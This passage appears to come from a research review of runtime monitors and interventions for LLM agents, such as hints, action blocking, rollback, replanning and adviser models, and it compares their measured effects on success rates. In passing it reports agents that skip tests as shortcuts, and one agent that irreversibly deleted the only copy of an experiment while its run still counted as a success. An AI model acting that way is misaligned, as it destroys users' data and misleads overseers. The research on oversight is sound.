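A perfect critic never spoils a run, so the formula reduces to pr. The gains of 4 to 8 points mean that rollbacks rescued only 11% to 18% of failing runs. Because the critic's predictions are already perfect, raising these figures would take a more effective intervention. Choosing between two complete runs produces larger gains, but it takes about twice as much compute and also needs a perfect judge. In a small trial, a language model that saw only the final answers chose little better than chance.

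These limits apply to two very simple interventions, neither of which told the agent what was wrong, and to three models in one agent framework. More specific advice, such as LivePlan's, has raised success rates. The gain on ALFWorld was also close to the smallest the experiment could detect.

Some of the published counts conflict with the success rates. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1, which would have left its success almost unchanged, but its success fell sharply. They list more recoveries than disruptions for the other two models, but neither improved. The rates for individual models are therefore unreliable, but the fall in MiniMax-M2.1's success is far too large to be due to chance.

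As defined, r and d also include ordinary variation between runs. Qwen-3-8B solved 57% of the HotPotQA tasks in an average run, but 68% in at least one of two runs. A second run without any critic would therefore appear to rescue about 11 tasks in 100 and spoil about 11 others. In the set of 100 tasks above, the critic rescued 7 and spoiled 11. Vasudev and colleagues matched the random seeds of the runs they compared, which may remove some of this variation. A pilot could measure the remaining variation by running the agent twice without the critic and once with it.

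## What the interventions do and how well they work

Vasudev and colleagues' critic could only undo the latest action or add a general warning, but a program can do much more when a monitor flags a run. The table lists seven interventions from mildest to most severe. Its entries are inferred from how each intervention works, not measured in experiments.

| Intervention | What changes | Best suited to | How it can fail |
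|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | The context gains a message, and the agent decides what to do with it | Loops, drift, long stagnation | The agent ignores good advice or follows bad advice |
| Blocked action | The program refuses one action, and the agent has to choose another | Skipped tests, exact repeats, destructive commands | The agent insists, or the refused action was right |
| New plan | The agent gets new instructions for the rest of the task | A flawed approach | One error in the plan misdirects many steps |
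| Rollback and retry | The run returns to an earlier saved state | A recent mistake by the agent | The cause lies outside the agent or before the saved state |
| Fresh context | The conversation disappears, though files may stay | A history full of failed attempts | The agent repeats what it no longer remembers |
| Stronger model | Another model takes over | A task beyond the agent's ability | Costs rise, and the new model inherits earlier damage |
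| Stop | The run ends | A broken tool, an impossible task | The run would have succeeded |

### Hints

A false alarm does little harm if the agent can ignore the hint, but then the agent can also ignore a hint it needs. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system that reviews the work of data-science agents, addresses this through the wording of its message, which lists the problems found so far, each with evidence and a suggested fix. In its next step, the agent must respond to each problem by either acting on the suggestion or stating in one line why it doesn't apply yet. The message also explains that the attempt isn't over, so the agent has less reason to treat the feedback as a final verdict.

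*Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system that gives hints to agents in a coding tool that thousands of developers use at Meta. In a sample of about 42,900 runs, agents misbehaved in 29%. They failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14% and got into loops in 5%. Wink has a language model check the trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working, and inserts any hint as soon as it is ready. Because the agent doesn't wait for the check, it may have moved on by the time the hint arrives.

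In 5,194 conversations with a single hint, the agent recovered 91% of the time. An agent counted as recovered if a language model, reading the next 15 steps, found clear progress and no return of the same misbehaviour, even if the agent never completed the task. The 91% leaves out many relapses, because an agent that went wrong again would often receive a second hint and no longer count as a single-hint case. It also presumably includes some agents that would have recovered without a hint. In conversations with several hints, recovery was about 80%.

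A 15-day trial provides better evidence, because Nanda and colleagues turned the hints on for only half of the live traffic. In that half, tool failures, tokens per session and interventions by engineers all fell by statistically significant amounts.

### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan's monitors also respond with hints. Their main result for the prompted monitor, a 52% to 62% drop in repetition, comes from two sessions on one task, a discussion of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In one session, the average word overlap between consecutive steps fell from 0.367 to 0.176. The agent completed the task with and without the hint.

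The next test used the small model Gemma 4 E4B on six tasks, with three runs per condition. The table shows the change in quality divided by its usual spread. On this scale, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Task | Type | Prompted monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Prone to loops | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Prone to loops | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 | +0.87 |
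| Start-up design | Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choice of database | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The individual results are less clear-cut than Khan and Khan's conclusion that hints help with loop-prone and open-ended tasks but have no effect or do harm on structured ones. With both monitors, results got worse on one loop-prone task and improved on one structured task. For the prompted monitor, Khan and Khan give averages of +0.37 on loop-prone tasks and −0.29 on structured ones, but the figures in their table average close to zero for both types. Across all six tasks, the probe reduced repetition and the prompted monitor did not. Many of these differences could be due to chance, since this feasibility study had few runs and used the agent's own model to judge quality.

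The prompted monitor was also tested on two very small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Quality didn't change on any task, although the agents received about one hint per run. Such models may be too weak to use advice. However, the quality measure depended mostly on response length, so it could have missed an improvement.

### Blocking an action and advising on the next one

LivePlan gives the agent hints and blocks some of its actions. It uses fixed rules to detect trouble and a stronger model to give advice, which covers only the next step. The monitor checks each action before it runs and blocks any that would skip a phase or continue a repeating cycle. The agent then gets advice instead of a result. After five blocks in a row, the monitor lets the action through so that the run can't stall. For milder signs of trouble, such as a long search, it only adds advice.

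The program consults the stronger model at most once every five steps and uses fixed messages in between. That model receives the bug report, the recent steps, its previous advice and the fixed message for the problem the rules detected.

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average cost per task.

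| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.76% ($0.05) | 13.17% ($0.78) | 52.5% ($0.24) |
| New plan and second run | 18.79% ($0.23) | 18.18% ($1.16) | 50.38% ($0.34) |
| Rules with fixed messages | 25.00% ($0.11) | 18.94% ($0.98) | 54.17% ($0.23) |
| Advice every five steps | 28.79% ($0.12) | 26.14% ($0.84) | 54.54% ($0.32) |
| LivePlan | 34.09% ($0.15) | 28.41% ($1.04) | 57.95% ($0.24) |

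LivePlan was the most successful method with all three models, though MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest, gained only 5.5 percentage points. The cost per solved task fell from $5.92 to $3.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose from $0.23 to $0.44 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's runs grew from 16 to 30 steps on average because LivePlan stopped it from taking shortcuts such as skipping tests. Some of its improvement may come from working longer, but probably not all of it, since the version with fixed messages presumably blocked the same shortcuts and gained only about three points.

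In one example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and began testing it. Without a monitor, it kept writing test scripts that failed to run, and it ended at step 55 without fixing the bug. With LivePlan, the rule against long validation triggered at step 22, and the adviser recommended leaving the tests and examining the core logic. The agent corrected the code and submitted a working patch at step 33.

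Variation between runs affects these comparisons. When Liu and colleagues ran the unaided agents twice, 80% to 88% of tasks had the same outcome both times. On these stable tasks, LivePlan's gains were 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, about 60% of the gains on all tasks. These smaller figures are less affected by chance, but they leave out borderline tasks, where a little help may be most likely to change the outcome.

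Blocking can also prevent permanent damage, which the success rates don't measure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 agent runs, 75% of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet its run counted as a success. A later hint or retry can't restore such data. But a blocking rule has to recognise the action first, and a simple keyword search missed 77% of these cases.

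### When a whole new plan did harm

The "new plan" row in the table refers to SAGE, a method from another research group. SAGE lets the agent finish, gives the whole run to the adviser, and has the agent start again with a plan the adviser writes. This lowered the success rates of DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5 but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

In one case, the agent had fixed the bug by itself. The adviser then wrote a plan that included editing a file that didn't exist. On the second attempt, the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch. Liu and colleagues found that SAGE's plans often specified line numbers and pieces of code, and that these details were often wrong. The agents, which were weaker than the adviser, tended to follow the plans anyway. Advice on a single step can also be wrong, but it commits the agent to less than a full plan does.

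The next table shows how many failures each method turned into successes, followed by how many successes it turned into failures.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan and second run | 19 rescued, 26 spoiled | 28 rescued, 12 spoiled | 16 rescued, 22 spoiled |
| Rules with fixed messages | 25 rescued, 16 spoiled | 28 rescued, 13 spoiled | 15 rescued, 15 spoiled |
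| Advice every five steps | 35 rescued, 16 spoiled | 42 rescued, 11 spoiled | 22 rescued, 17 spoiled |
| LivePlan | 33 rescued, 2 spoiled | 38 rescued, 2 spoiled | 21 rescued, 7 spoiled |

SAGE's adviser didn't know whether the first run had succeeded, so the method also repeated tasks that the agent had already solved. If a reliable test had identified the failures first, the new plans could have corrected failed runs without ruining successful ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence against replanning without first checking for failure than against replanning in general.

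With LivePlan, DeepSeek-V3 failed only two of the tasks it had solved unaided. Chance alone should have produced more losses, since repeating the unaided run changed the outcome of about 16% of tasks. The monitor may also help the agent repeat successes that were partly luck, though the experiment can't confirm this.

### Rolling back and trying again

A rollback removes a mistake from the agent's history, but the agent may make it again. Dubey measured how much the message that comes with the retry matters. He used 55 runs with wrong results, all flagged by his checks on totals and required calls. The program returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, added one of several messages, and let the agent continue. He repeated every condition three times.

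| Message after the rollback | Runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 16% | 14.7 |
| A request to check the work again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| The finding, with its values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Plain resampling shows how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. Telling the agent which check failed worked better than resampling, and the difference remained significant after correction for the number of messages tested. None of the other results were significant after that correction.

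Supplying the values brought no further benefit, although 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. The difference between 45% and 36% is about five runs, and Dubey compared each message with plain resampling, not with the other messages, so the results don't show that the values did harm.

Having the agent retry after telling it which check had failed raised success from 52% to 73% across all 120 runs. The retries didn't turn any successes into failures, because the checks hadn't flagged any successful runs.

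Retries were much less useful when the agent wasn't the source of the problem. In a separate test, Dubey injected five kinds of failure into 25 live runs and tried to repair the run after every alarm. Repair helped only with drift from the goal, in four of five runs. When the tool was broken, a retry returned the same broken result. Repair didn't end loops either, and there the monitor helped mainly by stopping the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

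### Finding the step to return to

A rollback has to reach a point before the mistake. Dubey's short tasks had an obvious place to restart, but a run with 100 steps may not. Rahman and colleagues studied runs in software engineering, computer terminal work, and biological data analysis. They had people mark the first mistake in each run, meaning the earliest decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

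In runs with at least one mistake, the agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of these runs they never noticed the first mistake. Mistakes also tended to follow one another. In software engineering, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. Correcting the first mistake early could therefore prevent many others, though some of the pattern may arise because agents make mistakes throughout hard tasks.

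Current models are poor at finding the mistake in a failed run. Of six leading models that read complete runs, the best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps of it in 49%. A program could allow for this by returning to a point several steps before the suspected mistake, though it would then repeat some good work. A live monitor would have a harder task than these models, because it would have to judge each step without the ones that follow.

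Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels. It located first mistakes better than the much larger models. They then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task, without interrupting any of them:

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
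| SWE-bench Verified | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Choosing among finished attempts can't disrupt a run, but the user pays for every attempt. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Scout could also warn an agent of a mistake during a run, so it could go back before the mistake affects later steps. They haven't tested this, so the gains in the table are not evidence that locating a mistake allows an agent to repair it.

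### A robot with a limit on repairs

*META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that first tries to repair a single action and revises the whole task only if that fails. A language model writes both the program that controls the robot and a set of checks for each action. After a grasp, for example, the checks might test whether the gripper touched the object and whether the object left the table.

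If a check fails, a repair agent rewrites the code around that action and tries again. It has a limited number of turns, so the robot doesn't endlessly retry a grasp that can't work. If the problem persists, the robot records it and continues with the task. If the whole task fails, another repair agent reads the record of all the checks and revises the program or the checks themselves, and the robot starts the task again.

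With GPT-6 Astra writing the code, META-Robot succeeded in 69.8% to 99.6% of trials across six sets of simulated tasks. Without the checks on individual actions, the success rate was 9 to 20 percentage points lower. This shows that the checks are useful, but not how much the repair loop contributes, because Feng and colleagues didn't test the system with checks but no local repairs.

On one set of tasks, META-Robot succeeded in 95.8% of trials, while ASPIRE, an earlier system that learns reusable robot skills, succeeded in 60.0%. Part of this lead may come from the model that writes the code, since META-Robot did worse than ASPIRE on two of the six task sets when it used the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

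On a real robot, META-Robot succeeded in 44 of 56 trials. It weighed bottles successfully in all eight attempts but inserted a plug in only three of eight. In a towel-folding task, the camera couldn't show exactly when the gripper reached the thin cloth. The robot never succeeded with the camera alone, but it succeeded in five of eight trials when it also used readings of the forces on its joints. A repair loop needs this kind of evidence because it can't correct a failed grasp that its checks don't detect.

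### Fresh contexts, stronger models and stopping

A fresh context removes the failed attempts that might influence the agent's next choice, but it also removes what the agent has learned. RestartSmart, for example, solved more tasks when it kept the old code edits than when it discarded everything. Chen and colleagues found that losing history can also cause loops, even when a summary lists the agent's past actions.

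A stronger model can take over the task or only advise the agent. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 regularly review the work of a coding agent that used Qwen3-32B and give it general advice without writing any commands. This raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 8.8% to 26.8% and the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many of their tasks the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, would have solved by itself, so their results don't establish whether using it to advise a weak agent is better than replacing the agent with it, which would be simpler.

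Stopping a run can't make it succeed, but it limits waste when no other intervention is likely to work, as with the broken tools Dubey describes. The program can then pass the task to a person.

### Why some interventions help and others harm

Vasudev and colleagues' critic usually lowered success, while LivePlan and Dubey's checks raised it. These findings are compatible because the experiments differed in how often the agents failed without help, when the alarm triggered, what the message contained and who wrote it.

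An intervention can do less harm to an agent that usually fails, because the agent has few successes to lose. The critic did the most harm on question-answering and assistant tasks, and produced small gains in the simulated household, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time. LivePlan's largest gains on SWE-bench Pro were also for the two models that failed most often. But the failure rate can't explain every result. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks without the critic and did even worse with it. MiniMax-M2.5 failed only 26% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, yet LivePlan raised its success rate by five percentage points. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the failure rate.

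LivePlan seems to do better mainly because it spoils fewer runs. On SWE-bench Pro it rescued about 16% to 17% of failing runs, compared with 11% to 18% for Vasudev and colleagues' rollbacks triggered by a perfect alarm. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but LivePlan doesn't appear to be much better at rescuing runs.

The best test of the alarm is Liu and colleagues' comparison between LivePlan and advice every five steps, because both used the same adviser. With DeepSeek-V3, the two methods rescued almost the same number of runs, 33 and 35, but LivePlan spoiled only 2, while the fixed schedule spoiled 16. LivePlan's adviser still intervened in most runs, 94% of DeepSeek-V3's and 83% of MiniMax-M2.5's, but it did so less often within each run, an average of 1.5 times for MiniMax-M2.5 compared with 7.4 on the fixed schedule. LivePlan also called the adviser only when it detected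 a specific problem, and identified that problem for the adviser. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. Dubey's checks were precise in a stricter sense, since they flagged no correct runs.

Dubey's experiment is the most direct evidence on the effect of the message's content, because the runs and the rollback points were the same in every condition. LivePlan's fixed messages did 9 points worse than its adviser's messages with DeepSeek-V3, but the adviser was also a stronger model than the agent. Vasudev and colleagues compared their standard warning with the same intervention without any text. The warning lowered Qwen-3-8B's success from 52.0% to 49.7% and raised GLM-4.7's from 68.7% to 71.0%, but both differences are small enough to be chance. Advice on one step is plausibly safer than a whole plan, but LivePlan and SAGE differ in too many other ways to prove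 it.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the effect of the adviser's strength more directly. The Qwen3-32B agent solved 10.2% of tasks with an untrained 4-billion-parameter adviser and 26.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser. But an adviser doesn't have to be larger than the agent. Gandhi and colleagues trained advisers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on examples of Claude's advice, and also trained the smaller one on pairs of better and worse advice. These advisers improved six larger agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' assumption that an adviser must be more capable than the agent, unless "capable" refers only to giving advice. Nobody has tested whether a better adviser would have prevented the harm that Vasudev and colleagues observed.

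Timing and task type may also matter. Vasudev and colleagues' critic did most of its harm in the first two steps, whereas most of LivePlan's rules can't trigger until a pattern has formed over several steps. Coding agents can also run tests, which may expose bad advice before it does much damage. In a preliminary comparison, Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of those tasks, while terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. They attribute the difference to feedback such as failing tests. The same feedback might also protect an agent from a misguided intervention, but this is a conjecture.
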